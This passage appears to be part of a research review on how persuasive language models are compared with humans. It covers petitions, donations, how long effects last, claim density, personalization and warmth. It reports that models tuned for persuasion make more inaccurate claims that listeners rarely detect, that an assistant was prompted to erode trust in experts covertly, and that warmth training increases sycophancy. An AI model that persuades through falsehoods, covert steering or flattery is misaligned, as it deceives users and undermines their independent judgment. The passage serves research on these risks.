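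The age of the studies probably explains most of the conflict. The search ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message with no conversation. The human competitors also differed, because most of these studies compared a model's text with text people had written.

The meta-analysis is still useful for showing how much results vary. About three-quarters of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain these differences by model, topic and format, and in one analysis conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. But that analysis estimated five effects from 12 data points. It also ranked GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests it was fitting noise.

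Research on older kinds of software had similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. For current models in text conversations, the 2026 experiments are better evidence than either meta-analysis because they tested recent models directly against prepared and well-paid people. They come from one research group, though, so an independent replication would make the size of the lead more certain.

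### From opinion to action

In their 2026 study of political actions, Hackenburg and colleagues had models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, pig farming and child poverty. Anyone who agreed went to a separate website to enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

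The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Surprisingly, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

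Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 pp. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 pp, leading them through a series of small commitments by 20.6 pp, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7 pp.

Suppose campaigners start a petition for the street closure in Ines's town. One of her neighbours rates the plan at 90 out of 100 but has never got round to signing. A conversation that ends with a link and a suggestion to sign now may get her signature while her rating stays at 90. Another neighbour starts at 20, hears some good arguments and moves to 35, but would still never sign. A study would have to record both signatures and ratings to detect the effects of both conversations.

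The petition data fit this pattern. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Political scientists distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters, and a study that measures only opinions does not detect mobilisation.

Opinion and action may still be related despite the low correlations. The 0.18 is based on only eight strategies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. It also compares strategies rather than people, so it can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The difference between supporters and non-supporters is more informative because it is based on thousands of people.

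### Raising money against professional fundraisers

In the fourth experiment of the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on donations to Save the Children, a cause chosen to favour the human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked to one of the canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The researchers instructed the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the petition study.

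Compared with a control group that had a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

The model's advantage therefore extends beyond opinions to at least one kind of action. But the listeners could lose at most £1, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may differ for large or regular donations, votes and health decisions.

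### How long the effects last

In both of the large UK studies, opinions drifted back towards where they had started. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, depending on the set of conversations. In the expert comparison, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated their issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect right after (pp) | Effect later (pp) | Time between |
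|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 study | 8.80 | 3.17 | one month |
| Models, 2026 study | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders, 2026 study | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5 to 10 months |

The models' remaining effect of 1.9 percentage points has an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so it is small but probably real. The interval for the human persuaders runs from −1.1 to 1.9, so their effect may have disappeared. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but listeners were equally likely to return whether they had talked to a model or a person.

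The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by 64% a month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't just be participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument for the 1.9 pp that remained, but a weaker one for the other 11 pp, some of which may have been politeness that wore off along with the persuasion.

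About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

The drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better and had not faded after two months. This may be because a conspiracy theory makes a specific factual claim, and a person who learns why it is wrong may not need to hear the correction again. By contrast, people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

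### Why reach may matter more than strength

Researchers paid people to take part in all of these experiments. The conversations in the first three expert experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is long for a conversation with a stranger about policy.

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people encounter it as well as on how persuasive it is. Online content can reach anywhere from a few hundred people to millions, while the persuasive effects of different messages vary much less. If a campaign's conversations move people by 14 points but reach only 1% of voters, the average shift across all voters is 0.14 points. An advertisement that moves people by half a point but reaches 60% of voters produces a shift of 0.3 points, about twice as much. Replacing human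 persuaders with a model would not double the effect of each conversation, but a campaign could easily multiply its reach by ten.

A model can hold many conversations at once, so the supply of persuaders is no longer the main limit, but people still have to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for automated persuaders to contact people. Listeners may also learn to ignore arguments they recognise as machine-written.

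This argument is weaker for chat products that people use every day. A company that runs such a product already has an audience and decides which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could therefore pass to the suppliers of persuasive models even if everyone had equal access to them.

Regular use might also offset the fading, because someone who talks to the same model every week could hear an argument again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. The UK experiments measured the effect of separate conversations, so they cannot show whether the effects would add up over repeated ones.

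## Is it fluent writing or the amount of information that persuades?

In the expert comparison, the models moved opinions about 6 pp further than the debaters did. A model's messages differ from a debater's in several ways at once, and it is easy to lump them together as fluency. Researchers have measured them separately:

- speed, the time a persuader takes to reply
- length, the number of words
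- polish, meaning complex grammar and a wide vocabulary
- confident wording, such as "definitely" where someone else would write "maybe"
- claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation

The evidence suggests that making more claims persuades people more than polish or confident wording does. But a persuader who writes a lot quickly has room for more claims, so claim density tends to rise with speed and length. Because the three have mostly changed together, the evidence is weaker on whether claims matter apart from speed and length.

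### Slowing the model down

In the second of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a handicapped persuader that they call the constrained AI. The software held back each reply for about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' usual pace. Length was harder to control, because models follow a word limit only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

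E is the target average length (51 words), p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
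| Unconstrained model | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
| Constrained model | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | between 4 and 5 | −4.1 pp |

The model's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained model still moved opinions by nearly 10 pp compared with the control group. It used four-fifths fewer words per message and made two-thirds fewer claims, but its effect fell by only about 30%.

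Listeners also rated their partner after each conversation. On a 100-point scale, the constraint lowered their ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while listeners rated the constrained model 7.5 points more humanlike. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the constraint mainly removed information rather than warmth. That is reasonable, but people who changed their minds less may have rated the arguments lower for that reason alone.

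The experiment can't show which part of the handicap mattered, because speed, length and the number of claims all decreased at once. A long wait might bore people or give them time to think of objections. A short message might look like less effort. To separate these effects, researchers would need some models that write long messages slowly, some that write short ones quickly, and some that write long messages containing few facts.

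Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that long, instant replies overwhelm people before they can object. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, so if the idea were right, the models' effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. But in the follow-up months later, the models had kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders had.

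The models did not win by keeping people talking, either. The constrained model's conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average and the unconstrained model's 6.5.

### Polished sentences

Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *About the cognitive effort and moral-emotional language of LLM arguments*, analysed arguments by models and people from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models used more complex grammar and vocabulary than the people did, but Carrasco-Farre describes both as equally persuasive.

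Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a live quiz. Of the 1,242 people they recruited, 888 answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of these quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude or one of the other 354 people, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

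Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14. By a standard readability formula, Claude's text required about eight years of schooling and the human persuaders' text three and a half. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also wrote well above the human level, at about seven years of schooling, but it did not clearly beat the human persuaders from the first experiment (62.6% against 59.3% on comparable questions). Polished writing therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over human persuaders. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a message's reading level predicted its success, so polish may still have helped a little.

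### Confident wording

The quiz better supports a rival explanation, that models persuade because they sound certain. In the chats, Liu and colleagues counted hedges, such as "maybe", which express doubt; boosters, such as "deeply", which express a high degree of something; and maximizers, such as "completely" and "absolutely", which express the highest degree.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another:

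indirect effect = (how much more Claude used maximizers) × (how much compliance rose with maximizers)

Word frequency accounted for an estimated 1.5 percentage points (0.15 × 10.4) of the 7.6-point lead. The estimate was still 1.4 points when the same analysis included length, emotional tone, hedges and boosters. Length could have accounted for more, about 4.8 points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9.

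Liu and colleagues treat the result with caution. They did not randomly assign the wording, and maximizers may be more common in messages that persuade for other reasons. DeepSeek also used more maximizers than Claude and persuaded less.

In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders did, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' lead, so confident wording did not explain it. The two results may both be right, because a short exchange about a trivia question leaves little room for evidence, and confident wording may matter more there than in a 14-minute conversation about policy.

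### Evidence for claim density

The best evidence that information persuades comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions in the 2025 UK experiments, and the one to lead with facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions 2.29 pp further than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible (10.60 pp against 8.34, or 27% more). The next-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 pp, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain one.

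Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, the average number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with the average opinion afterwards, though the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99) because each part of the study had only eight instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. In a broader analysis of all the randomized conditions, claim density explained 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

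In the expert comparison, the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion also held for people. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average effect of 13 groups of persuaders against the logarithm of their average number of claims, and the line accounted for 89% of the variation between groups. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, so going from 5 to 10 claims helps as much as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, models and people differed by about 1 pp, and the direction depended on whether the constrained model was included. Neither difference was reliably different from zero.

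The researchers also entered the number of claims and the number of words into the same regression, which compares conversations of similar length that contain different numbers of claims. The number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This is some evidence that a long message does not persuade merely by being long, but the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and a persuader who includes many facts may also know the subject better.

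The conspiracy experiments test fluency without facts more directly. Costello and colleagues instructed one version of their model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and it achieved only about a third of the standard effect. According to another model's ratings, its opening messages used far more stories and metaphors than the standard version's, and somewhat more appeals to empathy. The model could still write well and was still trying to persuade, so good prose alone evidently isn't enough to produce the full effect. But the instruction removed reasoning along with facts, so the experiment can't show that the number of facts matters.

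Three results don't fit a simple rule that more claims mean more persuasion.

Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained model made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than they were. According to the logarithmic line, this difference in claims should have given the model an advantage of over 3 percentage points. Skilled people may persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing their claims better.

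Costello and colleagues also cut the model's replies from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims fell from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 pp per claim, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the fall in belief was 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. This political rule of thumb may not apply to conspiracy theories, where a few facts that address the person's own reasons could matter more than many general ones.

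The third result comes from training. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made openly available models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the same rate, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp of the gain, so the reward model must have selected for something else too, possibly more relevant claims or a better order.

### Why more claims might persuade

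Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining each one.

Suppose the model gives Ines, the bakery owner, ten facts about the street closure. If the first explanation is right, each fact helps slightly. If the second is right, nearly all the effect comes from the fact about short-stay parking, and a persuader who had asked about her customers could have sent only that one. If the third is right, any ten facts would impress her. Researchers could test this by sending people the same number of claims and varying how relevant the claims are.

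Newer models also seem to make more claims without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message in 1,500 conversations, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 UK experiments. However, the 0.70 is an average over many instructions and many models, some of them very small. The paper attributes the rise mainly to its newer model but notes that this was not a controlled comparison.

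### What makes a model more persuasive in training

A model can become more persuasive because it is larger or because of its post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation that went into a model's first training on text. Across 17 models spanning more than a ten-thousandfold range, the relationship was a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

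Ten times the computation adds 1.59 pp, and a hundred times adds 3.19 pp. The fairest comparison is among models that the researchers tuned in the same way, where the gain was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase. Among models that companies post-trained with their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

Results for the company models suggest that post-training can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 pp, while the August 2024 version moved them by 8.62. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger, moved them by 10.51 and 9.05. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o moved opinions 3.50 pp more than the older one, a bigger difference than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers assume that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, but they could not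 see what OpenAI had changed, and their sizes for the company models are outside estimates.

This comparison gives no evidence that OpenAI tried to make GPT-4o better at political argument. A company can apparently make a model more persuasive as a side effect of ordinary product work.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Having a model imitate earlier successful conversations added only 0.26 percentage points, which could have been chance. Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies worked better. If the candidates' predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The benefit therefore depends on how much the candidates differ and how accurate the predictions are.

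For openly available models, this selection raised the effect by 2.32 pp, from 7.3 pp. A small version of Llama that can run on a laptop went from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Company models started at 9.8 pp and gained only 0.63 pp on average. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be because these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from.

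The researchers warn that powerful organisations with the best post-training methods could gain an advantage in shaping public opinion, and that people with few resources could turn a small model into a strong persuader without the safeguards that companies put on their own models. A company can monitor or restrict a model on its own servers, but not one on someone else's laptop. However, the later experiments used much stronger models than the small Llama, so these figures don't show that a laptop model would match the best current systems.

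Personalization added less than any of the successful methods above.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When instructed to lead with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Selection by the reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the openly available models.

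Larger models were more accurate when the researchers had tuned them all in the same way, but large company models could still be inaccurate. In one experiment, fact-checking software rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same as for a small Llama model. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information. They fitted a statistical model to part of the data, used it to predict the most persuasive conversations in the rest, and measured the actual effect in the top 500. Using separate data for the predictions reduces the risk of selecting conversations that succeeded by luck.

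| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures are from the accepted version of the paper. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 29.7% inaccurate claims and 22.1 claims per conversation. In both versions, a listener in the most persuasive conditions heard about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. They also heard about three times as many accurate claims as in an average conversation.

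One possible reason for the loss of accuracy is that a model soon runs out of well-known facts. It may easily get its first five claims about carbon emissions right, but the twentieth may need an obscure statistic that it is more likely to get wrong. The experiments did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the whole decline, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 differed for reasons the researchers could not observe.

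### Does falsehood persuade, or only accompany persuasion?

If false claims themselves persuaded people, making a model more honest would make it less persuasive. If they were only a by-product of making many claims, a developer might be able to remove them without making the model much less persuasive. Most of the evidence supports the by-product explanation, but the most direct test was weak.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions were almost equally accurate. A test with a much bigger difference in accuracy might produce a different result.

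The researchers also compared all their conditions using a regression:

average opinion change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

The estimate of c was not reliably above zero in any of the studies. It would be positive if false claims persuaded more than true ones, because then, of two conversations with the same number of claims, the one with more false claims would persuade more.

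The expert comparison leads to a similar conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims alone explained 75%.

Listeners mostly didn't notice when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up." Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' sense of having learned a lot.

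Accuracy and persuasiveness can be partly separated. Training openly available models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. In the expert comparison, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A persuasive model therefore isn't necessarily dishonest, and developers don't have to make a model less persuasive to reduce its false claims.

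In the quiz, where every question had a correct answer, false arguments also lowered accuracy a lot. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%.

The quiz takers did become more suspicious, though. Compliance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question when Claude argued for wrong answers, but hardly changed when it argued for correct ones. Overall compliance with Claude was 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

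People could spot Claude's false claims because they already knew some of the answers. Few listeners know enough about electoral reform or carbon policy to check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of such conversations will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

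## Does responding to the individual make a model more persuasive?

A model can fit its replies to a person in at least four ways, and Ines the bakery owner could meet all of them in one evening. The model can answer her own argument that her customers drive. It can use facts it already has about her, such as her age, job or political party. It can be warm, perhaps by sympathising about her early mornings. Or it can agree with her and flatter her, saying she understands the street better than the council does.

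Different kinds of "personal" reply have different effects. Conversations persuade more than written messages, probably in part because the model answers the person's argument. Using personal data or a warm tone has added little in the experiments that compared it with a plain version of the same model. Flattery makes people surer of what they already think.

### Answering what the person said

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message that answered the person's own reasons for believing had most of the effect of a full conversation. This suggests that knowing those reasons helps a model a lot, and that later turns add less. But the message presumably also contained many facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from their relevance to the person.

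In their first UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added the person's first rating and written explanation to some models' instructions, so those models knew the objection before their first message. This increased persuasion by less than 1 percentage point. Knowing the objection may still matter a great deal, because the other models could learn it from the person's first reply. The comparison only measures the effect of knowing it a turn or two sooner.

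### Listening and shared values

Two strategies in the UK experiments, deep canvassing and moral reframing, required more attention to the listener than the others, and both had worked for human persuaders. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that door-to-door canvassers who drew out people's views before arguing reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives responded better to arguments for protecting the environment when the arguments appealed to purity.

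When models used these strategies, however, both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. If models persuade mainly by supplying facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, this may be because a model that spends three of its seven turns asking questions has fewer left for facts. At 0.30 pp per claim, five fewer claims would reduce its persuasive effect by about 1.5 pp.

There are other possible reasons. Moral reframing works only if the persuader identifies the listener's values correctly, and a few typed sentences give little evidence of them. Canvassers who listen patiently at the door also give up their own time and often share something from their own lives, which may make people more willing to reconsider, and a model can't do this in the same way. But the persuader being a machine can't be the whole explanation, because the human persuaders in the 2026 expert comparison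 who relied on stories, values and open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

The subject may matter too. Deep canvassing became known for changing feelings about a group of people, but the UK participants were rating policies, where new information may have more effect. The results also depend on how well the models followed a short description of each method, and a model trained to canvass might do better.

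### Personal data: a small gain in the UK

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personal data in two further ways. They trained some models on example conversations, about half of which came with information about the listener, including their first rating and written reasons, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how much the issue mattered to them. They also trained a reward model with the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that listener.

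Across all three methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average condition's effect. The interval rules out a large average benefit from these methods, and no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment.

### Personal data: the GPT-4 debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. They had 900 people in the US debate either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, with sides assigned at random, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

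Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For people who argued in favour, the researchers replaced each rating A with 6 − A, so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then compared the odds of ending above any given point on the scale, which is the chance of ending above it divided by the chance of not ending above it.

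People who debated GPT-4 with access to their data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement than people who debated a human without it (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This is an odds ratio of 1.812, from which the paper's headline figure follows:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time.

That figure compares a model that has data with a human who doesn't, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of debating a model. GPT-4 without data already had 21.9% higher odds than the human opponents, though the interval (−16.2% to 77.3%) includes zero. Comparing GPT-4 with and without data isolates the effect of the data. The original paper mistakenly described this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected in *Author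 Correction*. The corrected gain is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, and they now advise caution in crediting personalization for GPT-4's advantage.

### Why the two results differ

The correction removes much of the conflict. The interval for the debates runs from slightly worse odds to more than double, which includes a gain as small as the one in the UK. There were only 150 debates for each type of opponent, spread over 30 topics, while the UK estimate is based on tens of thousands of conversations.

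The designs could also produce a real difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so it had perhaps six sentences per debate. With so little space, choosing the right argument matters a lot, and knowing someone's age and politics might help. The UK models could make many more claims, so at least one might suit the listener even without personal data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because they found no difference in writing style between the two versions. Researchers could test whether reply length explains the difference by varying both length and access to personal data in the same experiment.

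The outcomes also differ. In most of the debates, people became more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. The only exception was debates against GPT-4 with personal data. By a simpler calculation, its advantage over human opponents was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of this advantage may come from stopping people from talking themselves into their assigned position. The UK participants had no side to defend, so there was less of this effect to prevent. If stating a view hardens it, this could also have weakened deep canvassing, which begins by getting people to state their views.

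The strength of people's opinions may matter too, but the debate results are too uncertain to tell. On the topics where opinions were strongest, GPT-4 with data had a 64.2% advantage over human opponents, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%.

A better prompt or richer data might also produce a larger gain. Salvi and colleagues used a very simple prompt and six basic facts, and they expect personality traits or moral values to work better. But the UK researchers used richer information, including people's own reasons, and still gained little.

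### Background references and a friendly tone

Personalization can look effective when every conversation includes it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that every conversation in the original conspiracy experiments was personalized. In the election research they describe, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy across three experiments, but there was no significant difference in a fourth, which included people who received untailored replies.

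Their own experiment therefore included an untailored assistant. They recruited 407 UK adults and told them about Harborview, an invented city that was considering a flood barrier. A panel of experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they asked questions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which was instructed to present the case against the experts without openly disagreeing with them. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

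All participants heard the same counterarguments, but the assistant presented them in one of four ways. In the contextualized version, it mentioned the person's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them to explain the arguments. In the warm version, it opened with a greeting and praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Emotional trust (1 to 7) | Competent trust (1 to 7) | Switched from approving to rejecting |
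|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 11.5 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 60.3% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.4 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 54.2% |
| Warm, no background | 4.0 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 57.5% |
| Warm and contextualized | 8.2 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 56.4% |

The percentages in the last column are out of the people who initially approved the budget. Emotional trust is how secure and comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, and competent trust is how honest and unbiased they thought it was.

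The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only background references made the drop about 7.6 points smaller, while adding both made it 3.6 points smaller, which could be chance. Neither feature clearly changed trust or reliance (which Yazan and colleagues define as following the AI's advice in a decision). In every group, more than half of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

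Yazan and colleagues offer possible reasons but tested none of them. Emojis and praise may make an assistant seem less competent, or reveal that it is trying to persuade. The background references added about 21 words unrelated to the budget to each answer, and irrelevant material can weaken a good argument. But the extra words can't explain why the two features together did better than either alone. The researchers suggest that personal references may suit a friendly assistant and seem odd from a formal one.

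I would not read much into the size of these differences. With about 100 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than the ones it found, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to be exaggerated. Averaged over the other feature, neither warmth nor contextualization had a clear effect. Everyone had an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds just from being asked twice. The city was also invented, and a wrong decision had no consequences for participants.

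The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is evidence that a plain assistant can draw people away from expert advice without tailoring. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tailoring in the debates with GPT-4, because Yazan and colleagues fixed the arguments in advance and personal information could change only how the assistant presented them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used personal information to choose its arguments.

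Unexpectedly, two kinds of trust were related to persuasion in opposite directions. People who found the assistant honest and unbiased tended to lose more confidence in the experts, while those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it tended to lose less, once the analysis accounted for the first kind of trust. But the researchers measured trust after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant as honest because it had already convinced them.

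### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Warmth may have little effect on how much people trust an assistant, but it can affect how trustworthy the assistant is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and then checked their answers. For the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same.

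The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked the plain questions, the average increase ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine, which is below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew when the question included a personal remark. When the message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the gap was 11 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

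Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have reduced accuracy in the same way. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold and direct style, and these models were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average accuracy gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

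One explanation is that people often soften the truth to protect someone's feelings, so kindness and white lies appear together in the text that models learn from. Another is that raters reward a pleasant reply even when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might help, though they didn't test this.

The researchers measured what the models wrote, not what users came to believe. The results therefore show that warm models are more likely to leave a false belief unchallenged, but not how much surer this makes the user. The newest of the five models dated from 2024, and companies use more elaborate training than the researchers did, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

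### Agreement and flattery

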